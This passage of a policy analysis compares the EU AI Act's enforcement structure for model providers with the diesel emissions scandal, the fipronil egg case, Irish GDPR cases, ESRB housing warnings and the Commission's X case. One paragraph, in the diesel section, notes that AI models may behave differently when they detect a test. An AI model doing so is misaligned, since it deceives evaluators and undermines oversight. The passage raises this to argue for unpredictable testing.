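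A new agency would also need its own management, lawyers and recruitment staff, and setting it up could take years. It would still depend on governments and Parliament for its budget. If the 40 specialists spent a year moving offices and rewriting procedures, warnings might take longer to handle than they do now.

A smaller change could bring some of the same benefit. The Commission could record the date the safety unit recommended action and the date a commissioner decided, and give both dates to the AI Board and the scientific panel. The Commission would keep its authority, but people outside it would be able to see a long political delay.

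### Answers to alerts by a deadline

The Office already has a two-week deadline for alerts, but it can restart the period by asking questions and can close an alert without explanation. Lawmakers could allow only one restart per alert and require written reasons for closing one. They could also set a deadline for the Commission to answer national authorities that ask it to examine a model. The Future of Life Institute's 2024 proposals would have made closures public but would not have limited restarts.

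These changes would require few resources, but the Commission could still refuse to investigate as long as it gave reasons. With only about 40 people in the safety unit, a stricter deadline might even lead the Office to close difficult alerts that it would otherwise keep open while it sought more evidence.

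## What happened when authority over other European warnings was divided

The Commission has had its powers over model providers for only four months, so there is little direct evidence on whether the AI Act's division of responsibilities will slow the response to a warning. Five older European cases give some idea. In four, several bodies shared responsibility. In the fifth, against the social network X, the Commission held all the powers it needed.

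| Case | Who held the warning | Who could act | Interval | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel emissions | The Commission's science service | National approval authorities | Internal e-mail about a suspicious car to the US case against Volkswagen | 41 months |
| Fipronil in eggs | Dutch food authority, later the Belgian one | National authorities, each in its own country | First Dutch tip to the EU-wide alert | 8 months |
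| Facebook and data protection | Irish data protection authority | The same authority, subject to objections from others | Complaint to final decision | 55 months |
| Housing loans | European Systemic Risk Board | National governments and supervisors | Public warnings to public recommendations | 34 months |
| X | The Commission | The Commission | Opening of proceedings to first fine | 24 months |

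The intervals begin and end with different kinds of events, so they cannot be used to rank the cases. Examining how the time was spent in each case is more useful.

### Diesel emissions

A manufacturer needs approval from one national authority to sell a new type of car in the EU, and that approval is valid in every member state. Until 2017, the emissions test for this approval took place only in a laboratory and followed a fixed driving pattern of about 20 minutes. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, began testing passenger cars on real roads in March 2007. It found that most diesel cars that met the limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory emitted far more on the road. The JRC presented these results at a workshop in November 2010 and published them two months later.

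A European Parliament committee of inquiry found that the Commission and national authorities had known about the gap between cars' emissions in the test and on the road since at least 2004 or 2005 (Gieseke and Gerbrandy, 2017, *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector*). They generally blamed the unrealistic test, and hardly anyone suspected a "defeat device", which weakens a car's emission controls outside the test.

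The clearest warning sign came on 30 April 2012, when a JRC e-mail described a diesel car that met the emission limits only between 20 and 30 °C, roughly the temperature range of the laboratory test. An official in the Commission's industry department replied that this was "a clear case of 'hard' cycle beating", meaning that the car was tuned to pass the test. No action followed. The department's director-general later told the inquiry that nobody had informed him. The American authorities publicly accused Volkswagen of using illegal software on 18 September 2015, more than three years after the e-mail.

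The Commission could not have withdrawn a car's approval, because only the national authority that had granted it could do so effectively. The Commission's main enforcement tool was to take a member state to court, and it concluded that looking for defeat devices was purely a national task. When approving cars, national authorities ran only the standard emissions test, which could not expose a defeat device. It was often unclear which national body was supposed to check cars already on sale.

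The committee blamed member states for breaking their duty to enforce the ban on defeat devices, and the Commission for neglecting its duty to oversee the member states. The Commission said in its defence that it had seen no clear evidence, and the committee answered that "evidence cannot be found unless it is sought".

Divided authority is only part of the explanation. The Commission had the right to ask national authorities how emission controls worked at low temperatures, but never did. The committee also attributed the slow introduction of road tests to industry pressure and to political priorities after the 2008 financial crisis. Car industry experts held more than half the seats in the working group that designed the new test, partly because the Commission lacked expertise of its own. Some governments did obstruct work on the test. Italy, Spain, France, Slovakia, Romania and Hungary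 prevented the majority needed to adopt the first set of rules, which postponed the vote.

The American case suggests that central enforcement works better, though imperfectly. Volkswagen had sold the cars in the United States since the 2009 model year, and the federal environment agency did not discover the software by itself. In May 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published road tests with suspicious results. The agency and its Californian counterpart then pressed Volkswagen to explain them, and the public accusation came 16 months after the study. In Europe, no approval authority had asked a manufacturer to disclose its emission strategy.

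The AI Act removes the largest legal obstacle in the diesel case. The Commission can question the provider of a model directly, test the model and restrict it without waiting for the country where the company has its European office. (EU lawmakers made a similar change for cars. Since September 2020 the Commission has been able to test them itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.)

The AI Act shares a less visible weakness. If a tester in the AI Office reports something odd to a superior, no rule sets a deadline for the warning to reach a commissioner or receive an answer. The two-week deadline applies only to alerts from the scientific panel. A finding like the JRC's could therefore go unanswered at the AI Office too, though in this case no national authority would share responsibility.

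Like the cars, models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Experts told the inquiry that the cars' software was too complex to search routinely for cheating, but that varying the test conditions could reveal suspicious behaviour. The same is probably true of a model with billions of parameters. Full access to its weights is valuable, but evaluators would still need tests that the company cannot predict.

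### Fipronil in eggs

In the summer of 2017, European authorities took large numbers of eggs off the market because they contained fipronil, an insecticide that is illegal to use on animals kept for food. The Dutch company Chickfriend had treated poultry houses with it to kill red mites. The Dutch government asked Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, to investigate how the country had handled the case.

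The reconstruction in *Onderzoek fipronil in eieren* (Sorgdrager, 2018) starts on 7 November 2016, when criminal investigators at the NVWA, the Dutch food safety authority, received their first report. Two weeks later they had three. One came from an NVWA inspector, whose informant had described large-scale use of fipronil and said it would end up in eggs.

On 30 January 2017 the investigators met the NVWA's own risk assessors. They agreed that there was no acute danger to public health, mainly because nobody knew how much fipronil was reaching the food. The meeting had no minutes. Afterwards, the head of the assessment unit wrote to colleagues that the investigators would try to have animal organs analysed. The investigators told Sorgdrager that they did not recognise this account, and the analysis never took place.

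The case was then held until a scheduled meeting on 24 April, where a criminal investigation was approved. From May the prosecutor repeatedly asked for investigators and did not get them. FoodNavigator's *‘Complex and unclear’ safety system contributed to fipronil scandal, Dutch probe finds* (2018) also reports that a "lack of capacity" held up the investigation.

On 2 June, 207 days after the first Dutch report, an egg-processing company in Belgium told the national food authority that it had found too much fipronil in its eggs. The authority did not know at once where the fipronil came from. Animal feed was another possible source, and a Dutch laboratory produced a conflicting result because its test covered too few substances.

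The Belgians asked the NVWA about Chickfriend on 19 June. Nine days later the NVWA replied that it had no information against the company. This was wrong, but the inspectors who searched their files could not find the tips that the criminal investigators held.

The NVWA and another inspectorate, the ILT, then disagreed about which of them should visit Chickfriend. The NVWA thought the ILT should, because it supervised professional pest controllers. The ILT replied that Chickfriend had no pest-control licence and so was outside its supervision, and pointed to a 2008 document that gave the NVWA the lead on farms. An NVWA team leader ended the argument on 3 July by offering to do the inspection, which took place on 7 July. The inspection then became a criminal case, and on 13 July the NVWA told the Belgians that they needed a formal judicial order to get the company's records. The two countries'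 prosecutors settled the matter within a week.

Belgium sent an alert through the EU's Rapid Alert System for Food and Feed on 20 July 2017, 255 days after the first Dutch report and 48 days after the Belgian finding. According to the American news site KSL, a Commission spokeswoman said member states had given "no information about this contamination incident" before that date, although the law requires them to report a threat to health immediately. By mid-September the first notification had led to nearly 600 follow-up alerts, according to FoodNavigator's *Almost 600 fipronil alerts in RASFF* (2017).

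The argument between the two Dutch inspectorates lasted about five of the 255 days. It arose from unclear rules, and nothing in the inquiry suggests that either was trying to protect its jurisdiction. Much more time passed inside the NVWA. Sorgdrager found that it used more than six systems to record different kinds of reports and that staff often relied on personal contacts to pass them on. No one was ever required to bring all the reports and the relevant experts together to assess the danger. Sorgdrager concluded that the NVWA could have acted under pesticide law as early as the end of 2016, without waiting for a criminal case.

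The European Commission's *Conclusions from the Ministerial Conference* (2017) records the lessons EU and national officials drew. Ministers wanted to connect the food alert system to the separate system in which countries exchange information about suspected fraud. They also asked for criteria for when the EU should coordinate a response, and procedures to move information quickly from prosecutors to health authorities. They agreed to consider a single contact point in each country.

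The AI Act already requires single contact points and quick reports of serious incidents. These duties would not have helped much with the Dutch tips of 2016, which described an illegal practice before anyone had measured its effects. Article 79 requires a national authority to share the results of its evaluation if it believes that a dangerous product breaks the rules beyond its own borders, but this duty applies only after the authority has carried out the evaluation. An authority with three tips about a recruitment tool and no free inspectors could keep them to itself for months, as the NVWA did.

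### Cross-border data protection cases

The GDPR divides authority differently. A company that operates in several EU countries deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country of its main European office. For many American technology companies this is the Irish Data Protection Commission. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which may object. If the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, makes a binding decision.

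The dates of three well-known Irish cases make it possible to separate the investigation from the disagreement.

| Company | Start | Draft sent to other authorities | Final decision | Total | Share of time after the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | January 2019 | May 2020 | December 2020 | 23 months | 29% |
| WhatsApp | December 2018 | December 2020 | August 2021 | 32 months | 24% |
| Facebook | May 2018 | October 2021 | December 2022 | 55 months | 27% |

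In all three cases, other authorities objected and the Board had to decide. But the single authority in charge took roughly three quarters of the total time to send them a draft. Three prominent cases are not a representative sample, and the dates do not show whether the Irish authority was short of staff, cautious about lawsuits or dealing with hard questions.

The objections added months but changed the results. Ireland had proposed fining WhatsApp up to €50 million and Facebook up to €36 million. The final fines were €225 million and €210 million. The other authorities also overturned Ireland's main legal finding in the Facebook case, which was that the company could rely on its contract with users to justify personalised advertising.

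The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined how the Commission was monitoring Irish enforcement of the GDPR. In December 2022 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to obtain an overview of the large Irish cases every two months. The law firm Matheson's *New era for cross border GDPR enforcement* notes wider criticism of delays and procedures that differed between countries.

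Parliament and the Council responded by adopting a regulation on procedure on 26 November 2025, according to Pingen (2026), in *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*. It sets deadlines of 15 months for a standard investigation, up to 12 more months for a particularly complex one, and 12 months for a case under a simplified procedure, according to Digital Watch's *New EU rules aim to accelerate GDPR complaint handling*. During the negotiations, Parliament also pressed for an electronic file that would give other authorities more information for their objections, according to the European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules*.

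The Irish authority took about 16 months to send out its draft decision in the Twitter case, 24 in the WhatsApp case and 40 in the Facebook case. If the time to a draft is the right measure, the Twitter and WhatsApp cases would meet the new limit only with an extension, and the Facebook case would exceed it even with one. It will take years to find out whether the deadlines work, because they cover only cases that begin after 2 April 2027.

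Under the AI Act, no group of national authorities can object to the Commission's decisions about models. This avoids the disputes that took up a quarter of the time in the Irish cases, but it also means nobody can correct a weak decision before it becomes final, since the AI Board can only comment. The Act's closest equivalent to the GDPR procedure is the safeguard procedure for national bans on AI products. A ban can stay in force while the Commission decides, whereas a company under investigation in Ireland could usually continue as before.

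The AI Act sets no deadline for investigations, a weakness it shares with the original GDPR. From April 2027, EU law will set a firmer timetable for handling a company's misuse of personal data than for handling a dangerous model.

### The European Systemic Risk Board

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) watches for dangers to the EU's financial system as a whole, such as a housing bubble financed by risky loans. The board, which began work in January 2011, cannot give orders. Its founders wanted to prevent officials from receiving a warning and doing nothing, as they could before the 2008 crisis. In a February 2009 report on the crisis for the Commission, an expert group led by Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the International Monetary Fund, had recommended a compulsory follow-up to risk warnings.

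The result was a duty usually called "act or explain". A government or supervisor that receives an ESRB recommendation must report what it has done or justify doing nothing. If the ESRB finds the justification inadequate, it informs the European Parliament and the Council, among others. The duty covers only recommendations, not the warnings that the ESRB can also issue to describe a danger.

Housing loans allow a rough comparison of warnings and recommendations. In November 2016 the ESRB published warnings to eight countries about rising house prices or household debt. In September 2019 it issued recommendations to six of them: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden. It issued one to Austria in February 2022. The ESRB therefore eventually decided that a warning had not been enough for seven of the eight countries. Some of them had taken measures after 2016, but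 these had not removed the danger.

The ESRB issued a warning to Germany in 2019 and adopted a recommendation in December 2021. In January 2022, the German financial supervisor announced higher capital requirements for banks, including an extra buffer for home loans. This was quick, although German officials had their own worries about house prices and might have acted anyway. The ESRB had also asked for a law that would let supervisors limit loans relative to borrowers' incomes. The German parliament had to pass that law, and two years later it still had not.

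The ESRB grades answers from fully compliant to non-compliant, with separate grades for inaction with a good or a poor explanation. Its published assessments have generally been favourable. But a good grade only means that the recipient did what the ESRB asked or had an acceptable reason not to, and the danger may remain. The ESRB may also grade leniently, because the heads of national central banks vote on its board and their institutions are often among those that have to answer.

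The AI Office has two weeks to decide what to do about a qualified alert, while an ESRB recommendation often allows a year or more. The Office can also order a company to act, which the ESRB cannot do. However, the AI Act does not include the "explain" part of "act or explain", so the Office can close an alert without giving the scientific panel a reason.

If the AI Office explained why it had not acted on a warning, the panel could repeat a test whose evidence the Office doubted. Lawmakers could address a missing legal basis, and the EU budget could address a lack of staff. The German example suggests that a duty to answer works best when the recipient already has the power to do what is asked. The AI Office mostly has that power, so a duty to explain might work better there than in housing finance.

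The ESRB's board can publish a warning or recommendation by a two-thirds vote, and it has usually published those on housing within about three months. Parliamentarians and journalists can then ask a government for its response. The scientific panel has no similar rule on how or when it may publish an alert.

### X under the Digital Services Act

Central enforcement avoids most of these handovers but can still be slow, as the Commission's case against X shows. The Digital Services Act makes the Commission the main supervisor of the largest online platforms, and X's duties under it took effect at the end of August 2023. On 12 October, days after the Hamas attack on Israel, the Commission sent X a formal request for information about illegal content and disinformation. It opened proceedings on 18 December 2023, published preliminary findings on 12 July 2024, and issued the first fine, of €120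 million, on 5 December 2025.

That was 718 days after the proceedings opened. The Commission issued its preliminary findings after 207 days, and X's defence and the final decision took the remaining 511. No national authority had to approve the decision. The dates don't show whether the process took this long because of careful legal work on the first decision of its kind, a lack of staff, or political hesitation. Some observers suspected that the Commission was avoiding a conflict with the United States during trade talks in 2025, but the timing alone does not prove it.

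The grounds for the fine are more troubling than the delay. The Commission fined X for misleading blue check marks, a poor advertisement archive and obstacles for researchers who wanted public data. It had not yet decided on illegal content and information manipulation, which had prompted its first request 26 months earlier. Breaches visible in the site's design were probably easier to prove than a failure to control a risk.

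The AI Act could produce the same pattern. It may be easier to fine a laboratory for a late document than to prove that it managed a systemic risk badly. But under the Act, the Commission can order a laboratory to change or withdraw a model without fining it first. The length of the X case is therefore a poor guide to how soon the Commission could restrict a model that helps people sabotage water plants, though a better guide to how long a dispute over blame might last.

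X, formerly Twitter, has been through both kinds of enforcement. The Irish data protection case, in which other countries objected, took 687 days from the start of the inquiry to a fine of €450,000. The Commission's case took 718 days, even though no country could object. The Irish case was simpler, concerning only the late reporting and poor documentation of a single data breach, and it was the fastest of the three Irish cases. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that central enforcement is quick merely because one body decides.

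Central enforcement has a clearer advantage at the beginning of a case. In 2012 the officials who read the JRC's e-mail worked for an institution that could not test cars for approval or withdraw them from sale. In June 2017 the Belgian authority needed Dutch help to get a Dutch company's records. The AI Office would face neither problem with a model provider, because it can demand the documents itself. Once the right authority has the evidence and the power to act, its staff, priorities and deadlines probably matter more than the number of other authorities.

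Divided enforcement offers some protection against a single authority that does nothing. The Dutch food authority, the NVWA, had tips about fipronil for seven months, but the alert came from Belgium, where a company had changed to a laboratory that tested for more substances. If the NVWA alone had been able to raise the alarm, the eggs would probably have stayed on sale for longer. For products built on AI models, another country's authority can still act if the first one doesn't. Only the Commission can restrict the models themselves, so a deadline for it would matter more. A 15-month limit, like the new standard one for data protection, would have required a decision on X by 18 March 2025, more than eight months before the fine.
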